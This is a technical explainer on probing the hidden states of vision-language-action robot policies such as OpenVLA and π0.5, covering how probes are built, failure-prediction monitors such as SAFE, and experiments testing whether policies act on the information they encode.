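# Probing the hidden states of robot policies to predict and steer their behaviour

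## Robot policies, their hidden states and probes

A robot policy is a neural network that maps a robot's observations to its next movements. It takes in camera images, and often a written instruction and readings from the robot's joints. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built from a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the web. Developers train that model further on recorded demonstrations of robots performing tasks so that it produces actions.

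VLAs often fail outside the conditions they were trained in. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for these policies, reports that they complete 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 per cent at unfamiliar ones. A failing arm may freeze, drop what it holds or move into something, and the policy gives no warning. But to produce each action, the policy computes long vectors of numbers at its intermediate layers, called hidden states or activations, and these may contain signs that an attempt is going wrong. Researchers therefore train probes, which are small models that estimate from the hidden states where objects are, how far a task has got, or whether the attempt is about to fail.

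### One control step

OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, is the simplest to follow. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes the model, which was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. Each control step begins with one camera image and an instruction. Two image encoders divide the image into 256 patches and turn each patch into a vector. One encoder contributes more about what things are, and the other more about where they are. A small network, the projector, maps these vectors into the space that the language model, Llama 2, uses for words. The patches and words, now both called tokens, enter the language model as one sequence. Each of its transformer layers updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it.

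OpenVLA has to output an action of seven numbers, which specify the change in the position and orientation of the robot's hand and a command to the gripper. Because a language model can only output tokens, the developers divided the usual range of each number into 256 bins and reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary to represent the bins. OpenVLA generates the seven action tokens one after another and produces about six actions a second on a consumer graphics card. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) points out that it works from the current image alone, with no history. It also gets no joint readings, so if a probe on OpenVLA recovers the pose of the arm, that information must have come from the image.

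Other VLAs leave the motion to a separate network, the action expert. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model from Physical Intelligence. Its vision-language part, with two billion parameters and 18 layers, takes in the images, the instruction and the joint readings, which are converted into text tokens. It first writes a short subtask, such as picking up a plate. The action expert, with 300 million parameters, then uses flow matching to generate a chunk of 50 successive actions in a single call. The chunk A starts as random noise. At each of ten steps, the network computes a direction V from noise towards plausible motion and updates the chunk by A ← A + V/10. On the robots in the paper, simple controllers track the resulting targets 50 times a second without collision detection, so they don't catch a bad chunk.

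In this design, the action expert draws on the tokens of the vision-language part, but no information flows back. Given the same observation and subtask, different noise can therefore lead to different motions while the hidden states of the vision-language part stay the same. A probe on these hidden states can detect the situation the robot is in, and perhaps what the policy tends to do in it, but not which of the possible motions the robot is about to make.

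*GR00T N1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's humanoid model, which also has a separate action module but connects it differently. The vision-language part runs at 10 hertz. The action module runs at 120 hertz and produces chunks of 16 actions in four denoising steps. It reads the language model's twelfth layer rather than its last, because NVIDIA found that the middle layer was faster and improved task success. Joint readings go only to the action module, so the only information available to a probe on the vision-language part comes from images and text. In π0.5, the same probe would also have access to joint readings. Results from one architecture may therefore not carry over to another, even with the same probe and task.

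Some policies are hybrids of the two families. OpenVLA-OFT, a later recipe for fine-tuning OpenVLA, keeps the language model but generates a whole chunk of actions in parallel (*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). It replaces the token output with a four-layer network that produces continuous numbers (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), most recent VLAs combine a vision-language model of two to four billion parameters with either discrete action tokens or a continuous flow-matching generator.

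### From hidden states to a probe

A transformer's hidden state after a given layer is a table with one row per token and d columns, where d is the width of the network (2,048 in the vision-language part of π0.5). Researchers record it by running the policy on stored observations or in live rollouts (complete attempts at a task) and saving the table at the layers they want to study. The policy's weights stay frozen throughout.

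The table is too large to be a convenient input, and the number of rows varies with the instruction. The usual remedy is pooling. Mean pooling averages the rows into a single vector of length d:

h = (1/N) · (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N)

where N is the number of tokens. The average no longer shows which token carried what, which could matter for a small object that fills two or three patches out of 256. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, adopt mean pooling on the assumption, borrowed from work on language models, that most of the relevant information survives it. *SAFE* treats the choice as something to tune: for models that emit tokens, it compares the first token, the last token and the mean, and keeps whichever works best on validation data. In an action expert the vectors also multiply across the actions of the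 chunk and across the denoising steps, and pooling has to cover those as well.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the pooled hidden state plus a constant:

ŷ = w·h + b

Here ŷ is the estimate, w is a vector of d weights and b is a single number. For π0.5, the probe has 2,049 parameters, while the network underneath has about two billion. Researchers fit the probe to a set of pairs (hᵢ, yᵢ), each containing a hidden state and the true value of the quantity at that moment. For a continuous quantity, such as the height of the gripper, they choose the w and b that minimise the sum of squared errors, Σ (w·hᵢ + b − yᵢ)². For a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether the gripper is closed, a sigmoid function converts the output into a probability, and cross-entropy loss replaces squared error. Buurmeijer and colleagues fit a separate probe for every quantity at every layer and score each on the tenth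 of the data they held back from fitting. For models that emit action tokens, they save the hidden states before the first such token appears, because otherwise the probe might just read off an action the model had already output.

Most of the effort in training a probe goes into getting the labels. The robot's own sensors record the pose of the arm, so those labels take no extra work. Task progress is almost as easy to label. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) labels each step of a successful demonstration with the fraction of time remaining, 1 − t/T, where t is the current step and T is the length of the demonstration. Failure labels take more effort because someone has to let the robot fail, and a person or a simulator has to judge the outcome.

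When a weighted sum is too crude, a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds an intermediate layer, ŷ = w₂·φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where φ is a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, so that the estimate can depend on combinations of features. A recurrent probe adds memory. At every step it updates a state r from the previous state and the new hidden state, rₜ = F(rₜ₋₁, hₜ), and computes its estimate from rₜ, so that a slow drift over many steps can affect the estimate. *SAFE* has both kinds, each with only one or two layers to limit overfitting. Its MLP produces a number between 0 and 1 at each step and adds these up over the rollout, while its recurrent probe is an LSTM, a standard network for sequences. Either trains in under a minute on one data-centre graphics card and adds less than a millisecond per call of the policy. However, the more a probe can compute for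 itself, the less its success reveals about how the policy has arranged the information.

Probing comes from image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear classifiers to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a machine, because they measure without interfering. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the probes' error at naming the object in a photograph fell almost continuously with depth, from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 31 per cent after the last block. No layer can add information about the photograph that was not in the pixels, but later layers rearrange that information until a weighted sum can extract it. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a quantity is, and a poor score does not prove that the quantity is absent.

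A probe can also score well on a quantity that the network has not learned or does not use. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of a small network for handwritten digits reduced the probes' error from 8 to 2 per cent before the network had been trained, because random transformations of an image can make it easier to classify.

### The loop

When the robot is running, the probe is part of a loop. The policy computes a hidden state, and the probe turns it into an estimate. The monitor turns the estimate into a failure score, which is higher when failure looks more likely. If the score crosses a threshold, an alarm triggers an intervention, which changes the robot's motion or stops it. The policy then computes the next hidden state from a new observation.

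The monitor of Bhardwaj and colleagues is the simplest example of the first half of the cycle. Their probe estimates the share of the task that remains. The score is this estimate minus the share that would remain at the same step of an average successful attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that successful attempts take 200 steps on average and the alarm threshold is 0.3. At step 150, a quarter of the task should remain. If the probe's estimate is 0.6, the score is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, and the alarm goes off. For the second half, *SAFE* assumes that the system either aborts the task or hands control to a person. Other interventions correct the motion or change the hidden states.

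The cycle can repeat only as often as the policy is called. A robot that carried out all 50 actions of a π0.5 chunk at 50 hertz before calling the network again would go one second without a new hidden state, long enough to knock over a glass. Many systems execute only the first part of each chunk and then replan, which shortens the gap but requires more computation. The cycle is also a closed loop, because each action changes what the policy observes next. An intervention may therefore lead the robot into situations that the probe's training data never covered.

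Three uses of hidden states are easily confused. Reading means estimating something about the present, such as the height of the gripper. Predicting means estimating something about the future, especially failure, using labels from the end of the rollout. Steering means editing the hidden state to change the action, for instance by adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector w. Buurmeijer and colleagues define reading and steering separately. They call a feature observable at a layer if a single function recovers it from the hidden state for every input, and controllable if a single rule for editing the hidden state brings the robot's behaviour into the target range for every input. Neither holds exactly in practice, so they treat both as matters of degree, and they note that successful reading does not establish that steering will work. For safety, this means that a monitor can be useful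 even if the policy does not use the quantity the probe recovers, because the alarm acts from outside the policy, whereas steering has no effect unless later layers respond to the edit.

### Measures and test beds

The usual measure for continuous quantities is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

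Failure scores are evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Suppose two failed rollouts have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful ones have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure at 0.9 scores higher than all three successes, and the failure at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Since a rollout has a score at every step, *SAFE* and Bhardwaj and colleagues use its highest score, because an alarm at any step counts as an alarm for the whole rollout. AUROC is computed without a threshold, so it doesn't show where to set one or whether the alarm would come in time to help.

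Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks for a robot arm. Its hardest suite, LIBERO-10, has ten long tasks. OpenVLA succeeds in 53.7 per cent of rollouts on this suite and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, in 85.2 per cent, so both produce failures to study. The simulator stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, whereas failed rollouts run to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would reach a perfect AUROC. To prevent this, *SAFE* compares all rollouts of a task at the length of the shortest one. LIBERO-plus, from Fei and colleagues (2025), is a perturbed variant of the benchmark for testing how robust VLAs are.

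DROID is a large dataset of demonstrations on real robot arms, recorded outside controlled laboratory conditions. The name also refers to the matching set-up of a Franka arm and cameras. The hardware test in *SAFE* used such an arm with a policy fine-tuned on DROID, and collected 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts for each of 13 tasks. The experimenters chose this even split, so it does not reflect the policy's natural failure rate. The split does not affect AUROC, but in a deployment where failures are rarer, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

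## What probes recover, and whether the policy acts on it

Probes of VLA hidden states recover whether a bowl is on a plate, where the gripper is, how the scene is about to change, and which object the instruction names. But a probe can score highly even if the policy doesn't use that information to choose an action.

### Objects, scene changes and poses

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, probed OpenVLA for facts that a person could put into words. They used a version fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, a suite of ten simulated tasks in which the arm picks up one of two black bowls and puts it on a plate. In every frame, detector functions labelled 224 statements about objects (such as "the bowl is on the plate") and 12 about the action (such as "the bowl is grasped") as true or false. They fitted two linear probes at each of 33 layers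 (the input to the language model and its 32 transformer layers), one for the object statements and one for the action statements.

Probe accuracy was above 0.90 at most layers for statements about both objects and actions, and clearly lower at the input. Lu and colleagues had expected objects to be readable in early layers and actions in later ones, but found no such order, which they attribute to their data. Apart from the two bowls, every object starts in the same place in all ten tasks, and the destination is always the plate, which made the probing task easy.

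The accuracy figures also make the probes look better than they are, because the researchers did not balance the true and false examples for each statement. They only dropped statements that were true in under 1 per cent or over 99 per cent of frames. For a statement that is true in 3 per cent of frames, a probe that always predicts "false" is right 97 per cent of the time. All the data came from successful attempts, five per task, so the scores don't measure how well the probes work once an attempt goes wrong.

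In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) averaged OpenVLA's image embeddings at step t into one vector, eₜ, to represent the scene. They then trained probes to predict the change over the next K steps, eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ, from the hidden state at step t. Predicting eₜ₊ₖ itself would have been too easy, because the scene hardly differs from one step to the next. On 400 episodes from four LIBERO suites, the best probes reached a test R² of 0.09 to 0.18 for one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 for thirty. The longer horizon is easier because noise dominates the change over a single step. MLP probes were never significantly better than linear ones.

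Their baseline probe received only the embeddings, before the language model had processed them. Probes with access to hidden states beat it in every suite and at every horizon. In 12 of the 16 combinations the best probe also received the embeddings, so the hidden states added information that a small probe could not extract from the embeddings alone. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, but the results also fit a more modest explanation. The hidden states must contain information about the next action, and because the robot performs the ten tasks in each suite in much the same way each time, the action and the stage of the task largely determine what the camera records next. To separate the two explanations, one would have to test what the hidden states predict for actions that the policy does not take.

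Buurmeijer and colleagues made the widest comparison. They probed π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST (a relative of π0 that generates action tokens) on LIBERO and DROID, and OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, another set of real-robot recordings. Across all pairings of model and dataset, probes on the best layer predicted the gripper's position with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00, and its orientation with an R² between 0.53 and 0.99. Probes also classified the gripper as open or closed almost perfectly.

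Actions were harder to recover than the robot's state throughout, which is discouraging for an operator who wants to know what the arm will do next. The action scores also fell by about a third between LIBERO and DROID, while the state scores hardly changed. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that policies trained on LIBERO's uniform demonstrations map each state to one action fairly rigidly, while human operators in the real world do different things in similar situations. They add that real action recordings are noisier, so a lower R² need not mean that the policy encodes actions less linearly. The action scores also call for caution because, in π0 and π0.5, the study probed only the vision-language part, whose hidden states do not determine the motion, and because the labels were actions from the datasets, averaged over a chunk, rather than the motions the policy itself would have produced.

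### What the inputs and the test split contribute

π0.5 had the highest average scores for continuous quantities. But this model takes the joint readings as input, and the position of the gripper follows from the joint angles by geometry. A probe that recovers it shows that the network has not discarded an input. OpenVLA's scores of at least 0.81 for position are more informative, since it gets no joint readings. Either way the practical gain is small, since the robot's own sensors measure its pose more precisely. Probes become useful for things that no sensor on the robot measures, such as whether a bowl has slipped off the plate.

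The choice of test data matters just as much, because successive camera frames are nearly identical. If researchers draw test frames at random from all episodes, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training set, and a probe with thousands of weights can score well by memorising the copy's label. Lu and colleagues avoided this by assigning whole episodes to either training or testing. Molinari and colleagues split their data chronologically, with 70 per cent for training and 15 per cent each for tuning and testing, which keeps most neighbouring frames on the same side. Buurmeijer and colleagues held back a tenth of their data but do not state whether they split it by frame or by episode, so near-copies may have raised some of their scores.

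Splitting by episode does not by itself test whether a probe works on new layouts, which a robot in a kitchen would meet every day. Lu and colleagues took their test episodes from the same ten tasks as their training episodes, with the same objects in the same places. A good score on such data shows only that a probe works on another attempt at a familiar task.

### Controls for the probe and for the policy

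A simple check is to shuffle the labels and fit the probe again. Molinari and colleagues did this 100 times for each of the 123 probes that had a positive R², and the probes fitted to shuffled labels never predicted anything. This rules out a lucky fit, but it does not show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself, because shuffling also destroys any regularity that the probe could exploit on its own.

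In *Designing and interpreting probes with control tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a stricter comparison for language models. They gave each word in the vocabulary the same random label wherever it occurred. No network can have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on this control task its selectivity. For the robot data of Lu and colleagues, an equivalent control would use an arbitrary set of answers for each of the ten tasks. If a probe scored 95 per cent on the real answers and 90 per cent on the invented ones, its selectivity would be five points, and most of its success might come from recognising which task was running. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Buurmeijer and colleagues report such a control.

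Even a highly selective probe says nothing about whether the policy uses what it finds. To learn that, researchers have to change the hidden state and watch the behaviour. Amnesic probing, another method from language research, removes a feature. If w is the weight vector of a linear probe, the edited state is

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) · w

Now w·h′ = 0, so the probe gives the same output for every input. If the robot behaves as before, it did not need the information along w. But other directions may carry the same information, so the experimenter has to fit new probes and remove their directions too, until no new probe can recover the information. As a control, removing random directions shows how much harm any edit of that size would do. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) uses a single projection of this kind to check its probes for actions.

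Activation swapping goes further and replaces the hidden state with one from another run. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5 carrying out task A. They then ran it on task B, with a different scene and instruction, and at every step overwrote two late layers of the action expert with the recording. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, the arm's motion resembled the original motion for task A more than the one for task B. The same kind of swap had far less effect on SmolVLA, a small model with 450 million parameters, and on GR00T N1.5. Their figures were 52.1 and 57.0 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. The strong effect on π0.5 is partly to be expected, because the overwritten layers lie just before the output and the swap replaces most of a finished motion.

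On a real UR10e arm, Grant and colleagues transplanted recorded states after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had stood during the recording. In all 50 rollouts, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air or whatever block was there. The states specified a place, not an object. In the training data, an object and its usual place go together, so a probe for "the target is the soup" may instead detect the spot where the soup normally stands. The probe will score the same in either case unless it is tested with the soup moved.

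### When the instruction names another object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, compared what a policy encodes about an instruction with what it does. They used LIBERO-Object, where the arm puts a named grocery item into a basket. Each of the ten scenes contains the item from the original instruction and five others. The researchers kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and changed only the item named in the instruction, for example from "pick up the ketchup" to "pick up the milk". The newly requested items were visible and within reach, and the policies had trained on each of them, though in other scenes.

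The experiments covered two vision-language-action models (VLAs), π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 (a later version of NVIDIA's model), and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future video as well as actions. They also included real-robot trials of the two VLAs in six scenes. A policy counted as "headed for" an object if it made a committed approach to it or tried to grasp it. All figures are percentages of trials.

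| Policy and setting | Headed for requested object | Headed for original object | Completed task with requested object | Completed task with original object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0 | 86.5 | 11.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3 | 96.5 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 80.8 | 5.8 | 74.2 |
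| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 94.2 | 3.3 | 90.8 |

The policies carried out the wrong task competently, and the same behaviour would have counted as success under the original instruction. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to how people collect robot data. Each scene nearly always comes with the same target, so a network can learn what to do from the image and hardly needs the instruction.

Three further experiments suggest that the policies still responded to language. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success rate on the original LIBERO-Object tasks from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent, although replacing only the nouns with random ones left it at 96.6. The researchers also replayed one successful rollout per model and, at each point where the policy planned its next chunk of actions, generated the actions again with a different instruction but the same images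 and noise. They applied the model's own output layer to intermediate hidden states to follow how the planned motion differed. Naming a new target changed the motion more than naming an absent object did, and a random sentence generally changed it most. These differences measure only how far the planned motion moved, not whether it moved towards the milk.

The third experiment probed only π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Jiang and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the instruction's tokens at a given layer for each of the 60 combinations of scene and requested item, then fitted a linear probe to predict the requested item from these averages. On held-out combinations, the probes were essentially perfect both before and after the models were fine-tuned, and the same was true for 36 combinations from the real scenes. Other probes identified the scene almost as well.

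This finding needs the same scrutiny as the joint readings, because the probe reads the tokens of the instruction, which include the item's name. Each of the ten items appears in six scenes, so the probe has usually seen the same word during training. Its success therefore shows that the word remains recoverable through the layers, but not that the network has connected "milk" with the carton in the image. Jiang and colleagues claim only to rule out one explanation for the policies' failures, that the target disappears from the instruction's hidden states. A probe on the action expert's tokens would have come closer to the decision.

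To find out where the information goes, Jiang and colleagues measured how much each input contributes to the action expert. In a transformer, every token collects a sum of vectors from other tokens, weighted by attention. They added up these weighted vectors over all layers and attention heads and computed what share came from the instruction. For π0.5 the share was 25.6 to 27.9 per cent on LIBERO, 9.7 per cent on the real robot and about 1.7 per cent on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. For GR00T N1.7 the shares were, in the same order, 18.5 to 23.4, 13.5 and about 12 per cent. Jiang and colleagues call the instruction's contribution weak. That is debatable on LIBERO, where an instruction has a dozen words and the images supply hundreds of tokens, so a quarter of the total is a large share per token. Even a low share would not prove that the policy ignores the instruction,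 since one word can decide an action.

They also looked at which part of the image the target word attends to. In the example they show, the instruction changes from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention stays on the tomato sauce, which the arm then grasps. The example is suggestive, but it is a single case, and they do not claim that the attention causes the error.

Their last analysis helps to explain how a probe can identify the requested item almost perfectly even when the robot doesn't follow the instruction. They broke down the instruction's hidden states, before and after fine-tuning, into 12 shared components and measured how much of each component's variation only the scene explains, and how much only the requested item explains. From the second layer onwards, fine-tuning shifted all 12 components towards the scene and away from the item, which then explained only a small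 part of the variation. A linear probe can still detect the item because fitting can put large weights on a small but reliable difference. The policy's later layers, however, were trained to predict the demonstrated action, and the scene predicted it well enough. This account remains a hypothesis, because Jiang and colleagues did not edit the components to see whether the choice of object would change.

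### Use depends on the situation

Grant and colleagues found that all the architectures they examined encoded the instruction, and that linear probes could easily tell prompts apart in the hidden states. Whether the instruction affected success, however, depended on whether the scene already made the goal clear. When they gave several policies an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 96 per cent of the LIBERO-Object tasks, compared with 99.2 per cent with the proper instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, where the image doesn't show which of several goals the user wants, its success fell from 98.8 to 12 per cent, and that of π0.5 fell from 90 to 6 per cent. Jiang and colleagues found a similar effect on LIBERO-Goal with random sentences, which reduced π0.5's success from 98.0 to 11.7 per cent.

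Grant and colleagues confirmed that the information can affect behaviour by running π0.5 with an empty instruction but copying in the vision-language activations from a run with the correct one. Success rose from 6 to 80 per cent on LIBERO-Goal and from 22 to 70 per cent on LIBERO-Object. The LIBERO-Object result is harder to interpret because an empty instruction is itself an unfamiliar input, so part of the original drop may reflect disturbance rather than a missing target. The policy's use of a feature can therefore vary between settings, and one experiment can't establish it for all of them. A developer who tested π0.5 only on LIBERO-Goal would wrongly conclude that it also follows instructions in a scene that always came with the same task.

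The same question arises for memory. Some policies receive the previous camera frame along with the current one, and one would expect them to use it when, for example, a hand blocks the view. *Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) examines two versions of Octo, a small policy with a window of two frames, as well as CronusVLA, which has half a billion parameters. Liao and Cao built 250 pairs of successive frames from BridgeData V2 and recorded the actions the policies output, without running a robot.

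A linear probe recovered the previous frame from the smaller Octo's hidden states with an R² of up to 0.40. But successive frames look much alike, so Liao and Cao predicted the previous frame from the current one and trained the probe to recover only the remainder, s − ŝ, where s describes the previous scene and ŝ is that prediction. In 81 variants of the probe, the best R² for the remainder was 0.019. The larger Octo reached 0.015 and CronusVLA −0.011. Nearly everything the first probe decoded about the previous frame was therefore also visible in the current one. The remainder test takes little compute and would suit many of the results above. For instance, it could measure what a probe recovers about the gripper beyond what the joint readings already give. Liao and Cao acknowledge that their test covers only what is linearly readable about the previous image, and that a policy might store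 something more abstract, such as how far the task has progressed.

The researchers then swapped the previous frame's hidden states for those from another episode and measured the shift in the action. Because Octo generates actions from noise, swapping a state with itself also appears to change the action a little, so they subtracted that amount. At layer 4, the swap shifted the action by 0.054 more with the current frame blacked out than with it intact, but this difference vanished by layer 6. Partial occlusion and blur made no significant difference. When they instead blocked Octo's attention to the previous frame, the effect also dropped sharply at layer 6, though a small part remained.

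Liao and Cao conclude that Octo uses past information only when the current frame is unavailable. Their table is less clear-cut, since the swap had a sizeable effect in the first layers even with the current frame intact. CronusVLA, by contrast, used the previous frame routinely and relied on it less when the current frame went black. Policies that encode equally little about the past can therefore differ in when they use it, and probing alone would not have revealed that difference.

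Training and architecture can affect whether a policy acts on the information it has. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) describes a policy that takes in a longer video history. The policy failed when its developers masked frames containing evidence needed for the current decision, but not when they masked other frames. In a counting task, hiding a stretch of video with no pick-and-place event did not change the policy's count. Splicing in video from another rollout redirected its behaviour, although the training data contained no such edits.

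### From a reading to a lever

A probe that works on new episodes can serve as a sensor, whether or not the policy uses the quantity being probed. In a small example, Lu and colleagues sent their probes' estimates at every step to DIARC, a reasoning system that works with explicit statements and can detect contradictions, such as when a bowl appears to be on the plate and in the drawer at once. They demonstrated live monitoring and left intervention to future work. The user has to know how accurate such a sensor is in the conditions where it will operate, which for a safety monitor include attempts that are going wrong.

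The designer of a monitor also has to choose the right quantity to estimate. Suppose someone asks a robot for a plastic cup, and it reaches for a kitchen knife because it usually picks up the knife in that scene. A probe on the instruction's tokens, like the one in the study by Jiang and colleagues, would still correctly decode "cup" as the arm moved towards the knife. A useful monitor would need a second estimate, of the object the arm is approaching, and would raise an alarm when the two differ. The second estimate could come from the action expert or from an ordinary camera system that tracks the gripper.

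Showing that a hidden state can steer a policy requires editing it and checking whether the action changes. Buurmeijer and colleagues changed π0.5's motions by editing its hidden states. But when Liao and Cao blacked out Octo's current frame and wrote the clean previous frame back into its hidden states, the action did not measurably recover, although the margin of error was wide. In CronusVLA, writing in another episode's past did shift the action towards that episode.

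## Predicting failure from hidden states

A monitor can recognise a failure that has already happened or predict one before it happens. If a robot drops a glass, an alarm afterwards can stop the arm from sweeping through the pieces, but only an earlier alarm can save the glass. Unlike AUROC, the early detection rate distinguishes between these two abilities. It is the share of failed rollouts in which the alarm comes no later than the failure, so someone has to mark when the failure happens in each one.

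What a probe learns to predict depends largely on the labels it is trained on. Researchers have trained probes to predict how a rollout will end, how far the task has progressed, or whether a failure is coming.

### The outcome of the rollout

The easiest failure label to obtain is the rollout's outcome. *SAFE* labels every step of a failed rollout 1 and every step of a successful one 0. Its two detectors take as input the hidden state from the policy's last layer, just before the policy converts it into action tokens or a direction of motion.

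The failure score of SAFE-MLP is the running sum of its outputs:

sₜ = σ(g(h₁)) + σ(g(h₂)) + … + σ(g(hₜ))

Here g is the MLP and σ the sigmoid function, so the failure score sₜ lies between 0 and t. Training minimises Σ (t − sₜ) on failed rollouts, which pushes the score towards its maximum, and Σ sₜ on successful ones, which pushes it towards zero. The score can only grow during a rollout, so an early sign of failure keeps it raised even if the robot recovers.

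SAFE-LSTM outputs a score between 0 and 1 at each step, and its training loss is the cross-entropy

−Σ [y log sₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − sₜ)]

where y is 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one. (The paper prints this formula without the leading minus sign, which would reward wrong answers.)

In simulation, *SAFE* tested both detectors on four combinations of policy and benchmark, with three random splits into training and unseen tasks. SAFE-LSTM reached an average AUROC of 0.82 on training tasks and 0.77 on unseen ones, and SAFE-MLP reached 0.81 and 0.78. A simpler method, which compares each new hidden state with its nearest neighbours among stored states from failed and successful rollouts, averaged 0.81 and 0.74. Training a probe therefore brought no clear gain on training tasks and a gain of 0.03 to 0.04 on unseen ones. With π0 on unseen tasks, sampling ten actions and measuring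 how much they varied did slightly better than either detector (0.75 against 0.73 for SAFE-MLP).

The idea for the detectors came from a two-dimensional map of π0-FAST's hidden states, in which failing attempts at different tasks end up in the same region. In *SAFE*'s example, the attempt enters this region when the robot drops a pot. The map therefore supports the claim that different failures produce similar hidden states once they are under way, but it is weaker evidence about the steps leading up to them.

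Park, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that outcome labels also contain errors. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, *SAFE* labels the reach and the grasp as failure, although the same movements occur in successful attempts. Park and colleagues keep the outcome label but change the loss. For each pair of a failed and a successful rollout, the highest score in the failed one must exceed the highest in the successful one by a margin. Their method then treats the step where the score rises most sharply as the presumed start of the failure, and requires the average score to be higher after that step than before it.

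They report up to 11.7 per cent higher balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of failures and successes that a detector classifies correctly) than the best competing classifier, and alarms close to the annotated start of the failure. However, the loss does not reward a score for peaking early. A score that peaks well after the carrot has landed on the table satisfies the comparison between rollouts as well as one that peaks before it lands.

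### Task progress

Progress labels need no failed rollouts at all. The linear probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues learns from successful demonstrations alone, and the failure score is the estimated minus the expected share of the task that remains:

sₜ = ŷₜ − (1 − t/μ)

where ŷₜ is the probe's estimate and μ the average length of a successful demonstration.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that μ is 200 steps, the alarm threshold is 0.3, and a cautious robot would finish successfully after 300 steps. A perfect probe would estimate the fraction of the task left at step t as 1 − t/300, so the score is t/200 − t/300 = t/600. It passes 0.3 just after step 180, and the alarm interrupts an attempt that only needed more time. Another robot works at normal speed but gets stuck at step 80, with 0.6 of the task left. From then on the score is 0.6 − (1 − t/200) = t/200 − 0.4, which passes 0.3 just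 after step 140. The alarm comes 60 steps after the robot gets stuck because the score grows only as fast as the delay does. A robot that smoothly puts the wrong item in the basket may never fall behind, so it may never trigger the alarm.

The formula could also predict failure from elapsed time alone. If the probe always output the same number c, the score would be c − 1 + t/μ, which rises steadily whatever the robot does. The highest score in a rollout would then depend only on how long the rollout lasted, and most failed rollouts could rank above the successful ones because they ran to the time limit. *SAFE* avoids this by comparing rollouts at equal length, but Bhardwaj and colleagues report neither such a comparison nor a baseline that uses only elapsed time. Their AUROC of 0.91 in simulation therefore doesn't show how much the hidden states contribute.

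The paper does apply the same recipe to other networks. A probe on π0.5 reached an AUROC of 0.93 in this comparison (the paper's main results give 0.909), and a probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built, reached 0.88. A probe on Robometer, a vision-language model that judges task progress from robot videos, reached only 0.61 before fine-tuning. The choice of hidden states therefore matters. But a bad probe can do worse than a prediction from elapsed time alone, so these comparisons don't show how much a good probe improves on that baseline. The PaliGemma result also suggests that much of the signal comes from a good description of the image, which a model can produce without learning to move a robot.

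The simulated test used 600 rollouts of six tasks from VLABench, another manipulation benchmark, and half of the rollouts were failures. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the progress probe detected no failures in the first quarter of the episode, 19 per cent by the halfway point and 64 per cent by the end. It detected them, on average, 60 per cent of the way through the episode. SAFE-LSTM, which was trained on 300 failed rollouts as well as the successful ones, detected 72 per cent of failures, on average 53 per cent of the way through.

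These times are measured from the start of the episode, so they do not show how many alarms came before the failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues marked the moment of each failure by hand, but used this only for a different measure, an AUROC over individual steps. Steps before the failure count as successes and later steps as failures, so a warning two seconds before the robot drops something lowers a monitor's score. The measure tests whether a monitor recognises a failure that has already happened. The progress probe scored 0.79 on it, below two monitors that use only images (0.86 and 0.85).

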